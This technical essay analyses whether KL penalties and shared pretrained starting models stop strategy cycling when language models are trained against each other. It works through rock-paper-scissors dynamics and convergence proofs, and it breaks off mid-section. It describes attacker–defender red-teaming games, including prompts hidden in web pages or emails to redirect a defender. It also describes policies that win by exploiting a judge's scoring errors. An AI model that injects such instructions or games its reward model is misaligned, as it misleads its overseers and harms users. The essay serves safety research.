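# Whether pretrained priors and KL penalties prevent strategy cycling when language models are trained against each other

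## Games between language models, strategy cycles and the KL penalty

A large language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and drawing one. Pretraining first sets those probabilities by fitting the model to a very large body of writing. Alignment training then adjusts them to make the model's answers more useful and less harmful, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible responses to each prompt.

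Several alignment methods train a language model in a game, where its reward depends on how well it does against another player that also produces text, usually another language model or a copy of itself. These methods are attractive because the opponent gets harder to beat as training goes on. But they risk strategy cycling, in which the players rotate among strategies that beat one another and later versions are no better against the full set of earlier ones. Some argue that language models mostly avoid this because they start from a shared pretrained model and are penalized for diverging from it.

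### The games

Self-play means training a model against itself, its past versions or an opponent that trains at the same time. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which identical copies of a model play one another and their games become training data. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) credits self-play with superhuman performance in chess and Go, but warns that it can produce cycles in which an agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions.

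In preference self-play, two policies respond to the same prompt and a judge (a reward model, a classifier or another language model) picks the better response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference model, which takes both responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. One player's payoff is that probability, and the other's is one minus it. An ordinary reward model instead gives each response a single score, so it always ranks the responses, even when people's preferences don't form a ranking.

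In attacker and defender games, the attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, or hides instructions in a web page or email that the defender will read while doing another task. The defender earns reward for staying safe and finishing its task. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at OpenAI against a varied set of defenders that trained alongside it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both roles.

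In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue against each other before a judge. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) cites it as a suggested use of self-play for language models. In a prover and verifier game, one model writes a solution and the other checks it. The verifier earns reward for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its solutions.

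### Rankings and loops

A game is transitive if its strategies can be ranked so that a higher one beats every lower one. Chess would be a fair example if results depended only on skill and not on how players' styles match up. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard non-transitive game, since paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes transitivity. Each round trains a policy to beat the latest one, on the expectation that it will also beat all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, each new policy beats the previous one, but training cycles through the same three moves without any overall improvement.

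Human preferences can also form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and three types of rater. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers response 1 to response 3, the third prefers response 3 to response 2, and each type is indifferent about everything else. No single rater has circular preferences. But if the three types are equally common, response 2 beats response 1, response 3 beats response 2, and response 1 beats response 3, each two times in three. A model trained only to beat its predecessor would go from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The responses could be ordinary summaries of a news story, one short, one detailed and one cautious.

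When the two sides have different roles, attacks are matched only against defences, so a cycle involves changes on both sides. Suppose attack A beats defence 1. The defender switches to defence 2, which stops A but not attack B, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then returns to defence 1, which stops B but not A, so the attacker can return to A.

Liu and colleagues' game shows how such a loop could arise. The defender loses points for giving harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker can win by eliciting either.

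| | Defence 1: answer when in doubt | Defence 2: refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A: a harmful request that looks harmless | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
| Attack B: a harmless request that looks harmful | Defender wins | Attacker wins |

Two things could break this loop. One is a third defence, a model that can tell the two kinds of request apart. It beats both attacks, so if training can reach it, the players have no reason to keep switching strategies. The other is a change in the rules, such as the one Liu and colleagues make. Their attacker rewrites seed prompts that are already harmful or harmless, and earns reward for preserving the seed's intent. This keeps the mix of A and B roughly balanced, so the attacker has little room to shift from one to the other.

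The training schedule also matters. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the attacker and defender take turns training for a set number of steps while the other is frozen. Each player therefore learns to beat a fixed opponent. If the turns are long and the game has a loop in it, this is close to the chase described above.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

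A game with a loop can still have a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players play each move a third of the time. In the table above, the attacker chooses A and B equally often, and the defender chooses its two defences equally often. A language model can play such a mixture because it samples its responses from a distribution.

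Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that standard by how much the best possible opponent gains against it. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives response 1 loses to response 2 two times in three, so the best opponent wins 67% of comparisons, about 17 percentage points more than the 50% expected in an even match. A policy that gives each response a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, since every opponent wins exactly half. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a closely related measure, the duality gap, which is never negative and reaches zero only at an equilibrium.

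Over a full cycle, the model spends about equal time on each response, so the average of its past policies is close to the equilibrium even though every individual policy is badly exploitable. Munos and colleagues note that many standard algorithms guarantee only that the average converges, while the current policy may keep oscillating. This guarantee is of little use to a developer who wants to release one model, and storing many past language models to play their average takes a lot of memory. The developer wants last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policy itself settles down.

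### The KL penalty

The penalty in the argument refers to a reference policy, written μ. This is a frozen model, usually the pretrained or instruction-tuned one from which game training starts. The distance between the trained policy π and μ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a finite set of responses, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

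KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / μ(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree.

Suppose there are two possible responses and μ gives each of them 50%. If training raises the first to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If μ instead gave the first response 1% and training raised it to 90%, the divergence would be 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8 nats. The final policy is the same in both cases, but the KL penalty is about ten times as large in the second because the reference model μ gave the first response such a low probability.

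With the penalty, a player maximises

expected win rate − τ × KL(π, μ)

where τ sets the penalty's strength. At τ = 0.1, the first shift costs about 0.04 of win rate and the second about 0.38. A player will still make the second move if it wins enough by it.

In the full game that Munos and colleagues study, both players incur a KL penalty, so the first player's payoff is the win rate of π over π′, minus τ × KL(π, μ), plus τ × KL(π′, μ). They prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which can be called the anchored equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the KL term makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, so it has a single best point, whereas the unpenalised payoff is linear and may have many.

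Some KL terms in training recipes serve a different purpose. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), the penalty measures distance from the latest frozen copy of the model, to limit the size of each update. This is a trust region whose centre moves during training, so small updates can still add up to a cycle. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) is an intermediate case because it periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. The term "KL anchor" is best reserved for a penalty on distance from a fixed μ.

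### Two claims in one argument

The argument that language models escape cycling runs together a claim about where the players start and a claim about what holds them there.

One argument against cycling concerns the pretrained prior, the distribution over outputs that a model has before any game training. Two players that begin as the same pretrained model write similar text and, on this view, differ mostly in qualities such as accuracy and organisation, so their answers can be ranked. Cycles may exist elsewhere in the space of possible texts, but play would never reach them. Azarafrooz and Faal (2024) make a similar argument in *Language Alignment via Nash-learning and Adaptive feedback*, where they credit "a shared common worldview" with preventing complicated behaviour.

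Even if the game has loops, the claim is that a fixed KL penalty pulls both players back towards the same reference policy μ, and that under suitable conditions this pull damps the cycling until the policies settle.

Players can share a pretrained starting model without a KL penalty, and a KL penalty can use a reference policy μ that isn't pretrained. Azarafrooz and Faal start both players from the same instruction-tuned model but use no reference policy, so any protection the shared model gives has to come from initialization. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) observe in *RSPO* that most existing self-play methods for alignment lack explicit regularization towards μ, so the same is true of those methods. The uniqueness result does not depend on μ being a pretrained model. If μ gave every response the same probability, the penalty would only reward randomness, and the anchored game would still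 have one equilibrium, even though μ would be a terrible language model.

The two claims also fail for different reasons. The claim about the start may fail if training can move the players far from where they started, or if the judge's preferences are circular among ordinary answers, as in the example of the three raters. The claim about the anchor may fail if τ is too small for the training steps in use, or if μ changes. So a run that stayed stable with both a pretrained start and an anchor is weak evidence for either claim alone.

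### Four different failures

People who worry about unstable games between models often have problems besides cycling in mind, and preventing cycling may not solve them.

The natural test for cycling is a cross-play matrix, a table of results for every saved version of one player against every saved version of the other. The matrix shows whether old attacks start working again, which is the sign of cycling. A success rate that rises and falls during training is not enough evidence, because the same curve would appear if the attacker kept finding new attacks and the defender kept learning to stop them.

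Attacker collapse is the narrowing of a trained attacker to a few kinds of attack. It can happen without strategy cycling. If one attack works against every available defence, the best attacker uses it every time, and the game is perfectly transitive at the top. Collapse can also happen when the defender never changes, which rules out a cycle. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that late in training, 83 to 88% of attacks shared a common opening when the defender trained alongside the attacker, compared with 80 to 92% when the defender was frozen. In one set of experiments by Wallace and colleagues, later attackers were almost uniformly better against all saved defenders, which is the opposite of cycling, yet their preliminary runs with a single defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks.

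A policy can also win by exploiting errors in the judge's scoring. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because the judge's scores are the payoffs. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium their defender responds safely to any prompt, but they define a safe response as one that the reward model scores at zero or above. If the reward model misjudges some kind of answer, training can converge smoothly on that answer. A KL penalty may help by keeping the policy near text that the judge is more likely to score accurately, and Tang and colleagues argue that self-play without one tends to over-optimise an inaccurate preference model. This effect is different from damping strategy cycles, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

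Narrow exploits are rare outputs that reliably beat an otherwise strong policy or judge. Samvelyan describes a case involving TiZero, a system that plays simulated football. Its developers had said that it mastered the full eleven-a-side game, but a search through unusual match situations found serious tactical weaknesses. Language models should be prone to similar weaknesses, because a player learns from the opponents it meets, and a weakness that almost no opponent triggers has almost no effect on its average reward.

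An anchor can even help hide a weakness of this sort. Suppose some attack always works, but μ would produce it once in a million tries. Using it every time would give the attacker a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from μ. At τ = 0.1 the penalty would be 1.38, more than any possible gain in win rate, which cannot exceed 1. The anchored attacker will therefore use it seldom or never, and the defender will get little practice against an attack that someone targeting the finished model can use without penalty.

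## How a fixed KL anchor damps a cycle

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and one policy π plays against itself. The learning rule, its step size and the strength of the KL anchor determine whether training reaches the equilibrium, where π plays each move a third of the time.

### Self-play without an anchor

Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule for games. At each update, the learner computes each move's average payoff against the opponent's current policy. It multiplies each move's probability by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the three probabilities so they sum to one.

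Suppose π plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Against that policy, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns +0.25 and scissors earns −0.25. With η = 1, one update raises paper to about 32%, cuts scissors to about 19% and leaves rock at about 49%. Later updates favour scissors and then rock again.

In continuous time, where training steps are infinitely small, the policy moves around a closed loop and the product of its three probabilities stays constant. The product starts at 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.031. At equilibrium it is 1/27, or about 0.037, so the policy cannot get there.

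*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved a general version of this for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every move some probability, a similar quantity stays constant, and almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. If every equilibrium leaves some moves out, the players gradually abandon those moves and circle among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each player always makes the same move.

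Real training takes steps of finite size, which turn the loop into an outward spiral. Each update responds to the opponent's previous strategy, so it moves along a tangent to the loop and lands slightly outside. It also divides the product of the probabilities by Z³, where Z is the sum of the three weights before rescaling. Z is greater than 1 everywhere except at equilibrium, so the product falls as the strategy spirals outward. The update above lowers it from 0.0313 to 0.0298. With η = 0.1, a small deviation from equilibrium grows by about 20% on each trip around the loop.

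*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that, in zero-sum games, multiplicative weights with finite steps drifts towards the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability, and then fluctuates erratically. One of the paper's own theorems about this drift does not apply to ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which fails one of its conditions, but the argument from the product applies to that game directly.

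The word "regularized" in the title of Mertikopoulos and colleagues' paper refers to a penalty that typically discourages concentrating on a few moves, not to an anchor. Their learner maximises its total payoff so far minus this penalty. The total keeps growing while the penalty stays the same size, so the penalty matters less over time. Multiplicative weights, one such learner, also results from maximising η × payoff − KL(π, π_t), where π_t is the policy before the update, so it is a pure trust region. Tightening the trust region slows the outward drift in rock-paper-scissors but never reverses it.

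### Why the average settles

Write θ for the log-probabilities of the three moves, ignoring any constant added to all three, since rescaling removes it. Write A for the table of payoffs, so that Aπ lists what each move earns against π. In continuous time, multiplicative weights is

dθ/dt = Aπ

Adding up both sides over a run of length T gives

θ(T) − θ(0) = T × A × (average of π over the run)

The left side stays bounded because the policy stays on its loop, so the payoffs against the average policy must shrink in proportion to 1/T. Every move earns a payoff of zero only against the policy that plays each move a third of the time, so the average converges to that policy.

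From the 50-25-25 start, the average policy's exploitability after 100 units of time is at most ln(4)/100, or about 0.014, and longer training lowers it further. But however long training runs, the current policy keeps returning to 50-25-25, where an opponent who always plays paper earns 0.25.

Many convergence proofs in game theory rely on regret, which measures how much more a player would have earned by sticking to the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret falls as 1/t under their dynamics even though play cycles forever. A proof of low regret is therefore not evidence that the final model is good.

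### Adding the anchor

Now add a KL penalty of strength τ, with a reference policy μ that plays each move a third of the time. The update gains one term:

dθ/dt = Aπ − τθ

The first term rotates the policy as before. The second shrinks every difference in log-probability at rate τ. A leaning towards paper, which would otherwise last until scissors made it unprofitable, now also fades by itself, so the policy needs less correction and overshoots less.

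Near equilibrium, if θ is shifted to sum to zero, each probability is approximately 1/3 + θ/3. The equation then becomes linear:

dθ/dt = (A/3 − τ)θ

The eigenvalues of this equation determine how fast a small deviation rotates and how fast it dies away. The payoff table A has eigenvalues 0 and ±√3i. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to adding the same constant to all three log-probabilities, which changes nothing. The other two become −τ ± i/√3, or about −τ ± 0.577i. A full rotation takes 2π/0.577, or about 10.9 units of time, and multiplies the size of the deviation by exp(−10.9τ). The eigenvalues are the same for two separately trained players with different starting points.

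With finite steps, each update multiplies a deviation by 1 + η(−τ ± 0.577i). The square of that number's size is (1 − ητ)² + η²/3, which is below 1 only if

η < 2τ / (τ² + 1/3)

The outward push from finite steps grows with the square of the step size η, while the anchor's inward pull grows with η, so the pull is stronger than the push when the steps are small.

| Anchor strength τ | Deviation left after one turn, continuous time | Turns until 1% is left | Step size below which the spiral shrinks |
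|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | about 4 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 90% | about 42 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 100% | never | none |

With a step size of η = 0.1, an anchor of 0.1 leaves about 41% of the deviation from equilibrium after each cycle, slightly more than in continuous time. An anchor of 0.01 lets the deviation grow by about 7.5% per cycle. The growth eventually stops because the anchor's pull increases with distance while the payoffs never exceed 1. But the policy then keeps circling the equilibrium at some distance indefinitely, even though an anchored game always has a unique equilibrium.

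In continuous time, convergence doesn't depend on starting nearby. If u is the uniform policy, then

d/dt KL(u, π) = −τ × [KL(u, π) + KL(π, u)]

The payoffs drop out because neither u nor π has an average advantage against π. The remaining term is negative everywhere except at equilibrium, so the policy converges from any starting point where all three moves have nonzero probability.

The strength of the loop matters as much as the strength of the anchor. In the earlier example of three types of rater, each response beats the next only two times in three, so the average payoffs are ±1/3 instead of ±1. The policy therefore rotates a third as fast, and the anchor acts for three times as long during each turn. At τ = 0.1, about 4% of the deviation remains after a turn. If loops between ordinary answers are mostly weak, a modest anchor could be enough to damp them. A pair of attacks that each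 completely defeat one defence would need a much stronger anchor.

Published values of τ that are based on win rates must be doubled to compare them with the values here, because win rates run from 0 to 1 and the payoffs here run from −1 to 1. Munos and colleagues chose τ = 0.008 for their summarisation experiments with language models, which corresponds to 0.016 here. At that setting, in continuous time, a full-strength rock-paper-scissors loop would keep about 84% of its deviation after each full turn.

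At η = 0.1, one cycle takes about 109 updates, so a run of 40 updates would end before the policy had completed half a cycle. Such a run would look stable whether or not the anchor was strong enough to damp the cycle.

### General results

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extends the continuous-time argument to games like poker, where players act in sequence without seeing everything. It adds a KL penalty to each player's reward, which in zero-sum games has the same form as in the anchored preference game. The paper proves that a weighted KL divergence between the anchored equilibrium and the current policy falls at least as fast as exp(−τt). In rock-paper-scissors, the divergence falls at about twice that rate near equilibrium.

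For the zero-sum form of the penalty, which suits learning from samples better, the guaranteed rate also contains a second factor, the smallest probability, across all decision points, that the opponent's play and chance lead there. Play may therefore settle very slowly in rare situations, such as conversations that begin with an opening the attacker almost never tries.

Perolat and colleagues also trained neural networks on Leduc poker, a small game with 936 information states. Of the final values of τ that they tried, 0.05 worked best, and they report that training might diverge at low values. We would expect something similar from the step-size limit in the table, though neural networks can also diverge for other reasons.

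Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, treat finite steps. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy by maximising

expected payoff − τ × KL(π, μ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t)

The second term anchors the policy to μ, the "magnet", and the third is a trust region. With a uniform magnet, the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours better moves but gives every move some probability. The result also holds for other magnets, and a pretrained model would be one example.

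The theorem requires a step size η of at most τ/L², where τ is the strength of the anchor and L bounds how much a change in the players' policies can change the payoffs of their moves. Under that condition, the divergence from the anchored equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at every update. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 1, so the largest allowed step equals τ. With that step, the guaranteed bound on the divergence halves about every 70 updates at τ = 0.1. Weakening the anchor tenfold, to τ = 0.01, raises that to about 6,900 updates.

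The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, magnetic mirror descent at τ = 0.1 converges with step sizes up to about 0.62. Without an anchor, the version of the algorithm that uses Euclidean distance becomes gradient descent-ascent, which Sokota and colleagues note cycles or diverges at any positive step size.

Experiments confirmed the fast convergence on payoff tables of at most 50 by 50 from the board game Diplomacy, and on small card, dice and board games with up to 9,300 positions. These games test the theorem well, but a language model chooses among more responses than anyone could list.

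#### Nash-MD

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues designed for preference games, Nash-MD, makes the current policy play a version of itself that has moved part of the way back to the reference. This opponent is a geometric mixture of the two:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

In other words, the learner averages the log-probabilities of the current policy and the reference, with weight ητ on the reference, and rescales. If π_t is 50-25-25, μ is uniform and ητ is 0.1, the mixture is about 48-26-26. The learner then takes a multiplicative-weights step that starts from the mixture and uses each response's win rate against it:

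π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) × exp(η × win rate of y against π_t^μ)

Standard anchored self-play can start from the same mixture, but it calculates win rates against the current model, π_t. Nash-MD needs only the current model and the reference, so the developer doesn't have to store earlier versions of the model.

The main theorem bounds the divergence from the anchored equilibrium π*:

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL(π*, π_t) + 2η²

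The first part comes from the pull towards μ, and 2η² allows for overshooting. The game's payoffs drop out of the bound because π* is the equilibrium of the penalised game, so it at least breaks even in that game against every opponent, including the mixture.

With a constant step size η, the bound never falls below 2η/τ nats. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step over time, setting η to 2/(τ(t+2)) at update t. The reference's weight in the mixture starts at 1 and falls to 2% after 98 updates. After T updates, the divergence is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)).

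This guarantees last-iterate convergence, but the bound is very loose when the anchor is weak. Munos and colleagues trained their summarisation models for 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008, which gives a bound of 12.5 nats. A policy that far from equilibrium could behave completely differently. The models may have converged much faster than the bound, but the theorem does not show that they did.

Shani and colleagues proved that the anchored update converges, at a speed that depends on the probability of the least likely response under μ, which is extremely small for long texts. In the theorem of Sokota and colleagues, the speed does not depend on that probability, provided that the step size is small enough for τ. Munos and colleagues cite the proof by Shani and colleagues, but they do not expect plain self-play to converge in its current policy, even when every response has its own adjustable probability.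 This seems too pessimistic for self-play with an anchor.

In the rock-paper-scissors example too, most of the damping comes from the anchor itself. Near equilibrium at τ = 0.1, playing the mixture instead of the current policy raises the largest stable step only from about 0.58 to about 0.67.

In the summarisation experiments, mixtures with a weight of 0.125 to 0.375 on the reference generally did better than anchored self-play or training against the reference alone. A larger model acting as judge preferred the 0.125 version to the self-play version in 59% of comparisons. These comparisons measure the quality of the final summaries, which could differ even if the self-play run never cycled.

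### What the proofs assume

#### Well-estimated gradients

Most of these proofs assume the learner knows exactly what every response would earn against the current opponent. Language-model training estimates this from a limited number of sampled responses. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the resulting noise is worse in self-play than in ordinary training. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so a noisy update also changes the opponent, which changes the best response the learner is trying to reach. In their bound, the extra error grows as τ gets smaller. Their convergence proof for noisy gradients requires the batch size to grow in proportion to the number of updates, but training runs typically use batches of roughly constant size.

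Sampling also changes the dynamics, because under ordinary policy gradient the expected change in a response's log-probability score is proportional to how often the model produces that response. Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, this slows both the rotation and the damping by a factor of three, so each full cycle still removes the same share of the deviation. For a response the model almost never produces, both the reward signal and the anchor's pull nearly vanish.

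#### Policies that can represent every update

The theorems for Nash-MD and magnetic mirror descent assume that training adjusts the probability of each response directly, so raising one probability changes the others only by rescaling them. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that discourages one attack can also change its answers to unrelated questions. There may be no parameter update that produces exactly the pull towards μ that the theorems assume.

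Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for parameterized policies if τm ≥ G², where G limits how fast the policy can change as its parameters change, and m measures how large the gradient must be when the policy is still far from a best response. Their assumptions hold for a simple softmax policy over a list of responses, with a suitable correction after each step, but nobody has shown that they hold for a large transformer. They warn that self-play may be unstable when the condition fails, even with the anchor, so they added a second, moving anchor in a method called Nash Prox.

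The language-model version of Nash-MD also differs from the theorem in other ways. Munos and colleagues cannot sample whole responses from the geometric mixture, so they mix the two models' next-token probabilities instead, which gives a different distribution. They take one gradient step instead of solving the full optimisation problem, as the theorem assumes, and they tune the mixture's weight separately from τ.

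#### A fixed judge and opposed payoffs

All three convergence results assume fixed payoffs. If a developer retrains the judge partway through a run, the anchored equilibrium moves, and the time to convergence has to be counted again from that point. A judge that trains alongside the model is another player, and the proofs cover it only if its rewards fit the game analyzed in them.

The theorems also restrict how the players' rewards relate to each other. They cover zero-sum games and the broader class that Perolat and colleagues study, which also allows rewards that depend only on a player's own output. An attacker could therefore receive a bonus for keeping to the intent of its seed prompt. A defender's reward for finishing its task also depends on what the attacker does, so it may take the game outside the theorems unless the attacker loses whatever the defender gains.

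#### A fixed reference

Each theorem covers convergence to the equilibrium for one particular μ. *NashDreamer* (2026), which applies magnetic mirror descent to games with hidden information, reports that no convergence results are known for that algorithm when the magnet changes or its strength declines during training. A recipe that periodically replaces μ with the current model therefore needs a separate argument for convergence.

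#### An anchor strong enough for the step size

Checking this takes one line of arithmetic in rock-paper-scissors, but in language-model training the learning rate acts on parameters, and no simple formula converts it into the η of these theorems. The strength of the strongest loop is also usually unknown. Developers tend to choose τ by other criteria. Munos and colleagues, for example, tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 and compared the resulting models, but did not test where cycling would begin. A nonzero τ therefore doesn't show that a run was within the stable limit. A better check would be to repeat the run with a smaller learning rate and compare the two cross-play matrices, since smaller steps should reduce cycling if the step size caused it.

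## What the anchored equilibrium gives up, and what happens when the anchor moves

The convergence results for a fixed KL anchor all concern the equilibrium of the penalised game. The penalty doesn't apply to someone attacking the finished model or to a rival model in a head-to-head comparison, so a policy that has fully converged can still lose to them.

### A settled policy that still loses

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference this problem never appears, because the penalty and the game both favour playing each move a third of the time. Suppose instead that μ plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 as before. At the anchored equilibrium, each move's probability is its reference probability, scaled by how well the move does against the equilibrium policy itself:

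π(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(payoff of y against π / τ)

At τ = 1, the solution is about 73% rock, 21% paper and 6% scissors. Against that policy, rock earns −0.14, paper earns 0.67 and scissors earns −0.53. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of those payoffs gives 0.693, 0.195 and 0.059, which rescale to the same 73-21-6 split, so training has converged. But an opponent who always plays paper still earns 0.67 a game, barely less than the 0.70 it earns against the untrained reference.

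At τ = 0.1, play settles near 35-39-26, and the best reply, still paper, earns about 0.09. A weaker anchor leaves less to exploit, but it also damps cycles more slowly. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this slowdown for a fixed anchor. If τ is set in proportion to ε to get within ε of the original equilibrium, the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε², so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many updates.

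### How much a reply can gain

Let π* be the anchored equilibrium of a symmetric game like this one, and suppose the opponent switches to always playing y. Always playing y has a KL divergence of ln(1/μ(y)) from the reference. Since no switch can pay in the penalised game,

payoff of y against π* − τ ln(1/μ(y)) ≤ −τ KL(π*, μ)

The right-hand side is what π* earns against itself, which is zero, minus its own penalty. KL divergence is never negative, so

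payoff of y against π* ≤ τ ln(1/μ(y))

The bound for paper at τ = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, and the true gain is 0.09. At τ = 1 the bound is 2.3, which is useless because no move can earn more than 1.

The same bound holds for win rates if the gain is measured as the excess over 50%. At the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues chose for summarisation, a response that μ produces once in a thousand tries can win at most 55.5% of comparisons, and one that μ produces once in a million tries can win at most 61%. Once ln(1/μ(y)) exceeds 62.5 nats, the bound allows any win rate. A text reaches that point after 57 words if μ gives each successive word a one-in-three chance.

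That is less serious than it sounds, because an opponent seldom depends on one exact wording. Suppose it draws from a class of replies in the same relative proportions as μ. Its KL divergence from μ is then the log of one over the class's total probability under μ, and its average gain is at most τ times that. This bound is small for a style of argument that μ uses in one response out of a hundred, even if each individual text is extremely unlikely. Particular wordings within the class can still do better than the average.

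The protection is therefore weakest against replies to which the reference model assigns low probability. The bound is only an upper limit, and many of these replies are bad. But when one does beat the policy, the anchor allows the weakness to remain.

When the two sides have different roles, μ(y) is the probability under the deviating player's reference model. A defender's protection against an attack therefore depends on how likely the attacker's reference model is to write it. If that model is an assistant that almost never writes attacks, ln(1/μ(y)) is large for most of them and the guarantee is weak. The defender's own anchor adds a further loss of up to τ times the KL divergence between its ideal policy and its reference.

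### Moving the anchor after play has settled

A developer can try to get the damping of a strong anchor without its bias by moving the anchor in stages. An inner loop trains the policy on the anchored game, with μ fixed, until the policy settles. An outer loop then sets μ to that policy and restarts the inner loop. Optimisation theorists call this the conceptual prox method, and both *Magnetic Preference Optimization* and COMAL adapt it to language models.

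The table follows this process from the 80-10-10 reference, with every stage solved exactly. Policies are percentages of rock, paper and scissors.

| Stages completed | Policy at τ = 1 | Best reply earns | Policy at τ = 0.1 | Best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80-10-10 | 0.70 | 80-10-10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 73-21-6 | 0.67 | 35-39-26 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 57-37-5 | 0.52 | 32-34-34 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 38-55-7 | 0.31 | 33-33-34 | under 0.005 |
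| 4 | 24-65-11 | 0.42 | | |

At τ = 1, the best reply to the policy earns more after the fourth stage than after the third, even though the policy moves closer to the original equilibrium, π_N. The KL divergence KL(π_N, π) falls from 0.31 to 0.26 nats during the fourth stage. The theory guarantees that this divergence falls, but not that exploitability does.

The guarantee follows from the formula for an anchored equilibrium. Write π′ for the policy that solves the current stage. Taking logarithms of the formula and averaging gives

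KL(π_N, μ) − KL(π_N, π′) − KL(π′, μ) = (payoff of π_N against π′ − payoff of π′ against itself) / τ

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every opponent. Each stage therefore brings the policy closer to π_N by at least KL(π′, μ), the distance it has just moved. This holds for any positive τ, so the developer can change τ between stages and never has to shrink it towards zero.

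Liu and colleagues use this inequality to prove that COMAL's current policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Their proof also assumes that the game has an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the initial model can produce. They call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than those in some related work, but it still looks demanding for a language model. Every response that an equilibrium uses must win exactly half its comparisons against that equilibrium, so any gibberish the initial model can produce would have to win half of its comparisons too. The inequality doesn't need this assumption, so the stages never move away from the equilibrium even if the proof of full convergence fails.

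*Magnetic Preference Optimization* proves a similar result, with magnetic mirror descent as the inner loop. Each stage brings the policy strictly closer to the set of original equilibria, unless it is already in that set, and the stage solutions converge.

#### A test with three responses

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL and several earlier algorithms on a game with three responses, a, b and c. Response b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. In the only equilibrium, a, b and c have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Every algorithm started from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

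Three of the earlier methods, iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO, cycled and moved away from the equilibrium. Iterative DPO repeatedly fits the model to prefer the winners among its own recent responses. It jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost always, because whichever response beat the current one looked best in the next batch of data. Iterative IPO uses a different loss that, when minimised exactly, amounts to a multiplicative-weights step, and SPPO approximates the same step.

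A fourth method, INPO, keeps a fixed reference and did settle, but on the anchored equilibrium. At the τ of 0.1 used in this test, that equilibrium is about 27% a, 28% b and 45% c. The best reply, c, beats this policy about 53% of the time. COMAL used the same τ and step size but replaced its reference after every 25 updates, and it reduced the gap to about 10⁻¹¹ over 5,000 updates.

The test supports the theory on both counts. The fixed anchor stopped the cycling completely, but its bias lowered performance against the best possible opponent by three percentage points, a loss many developers would accept.

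### A reference that resets every round

Some recipes replace the reference at every round, and on paper they resemble the staged methods. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, which applies the multiplicative-weights update to win rates:

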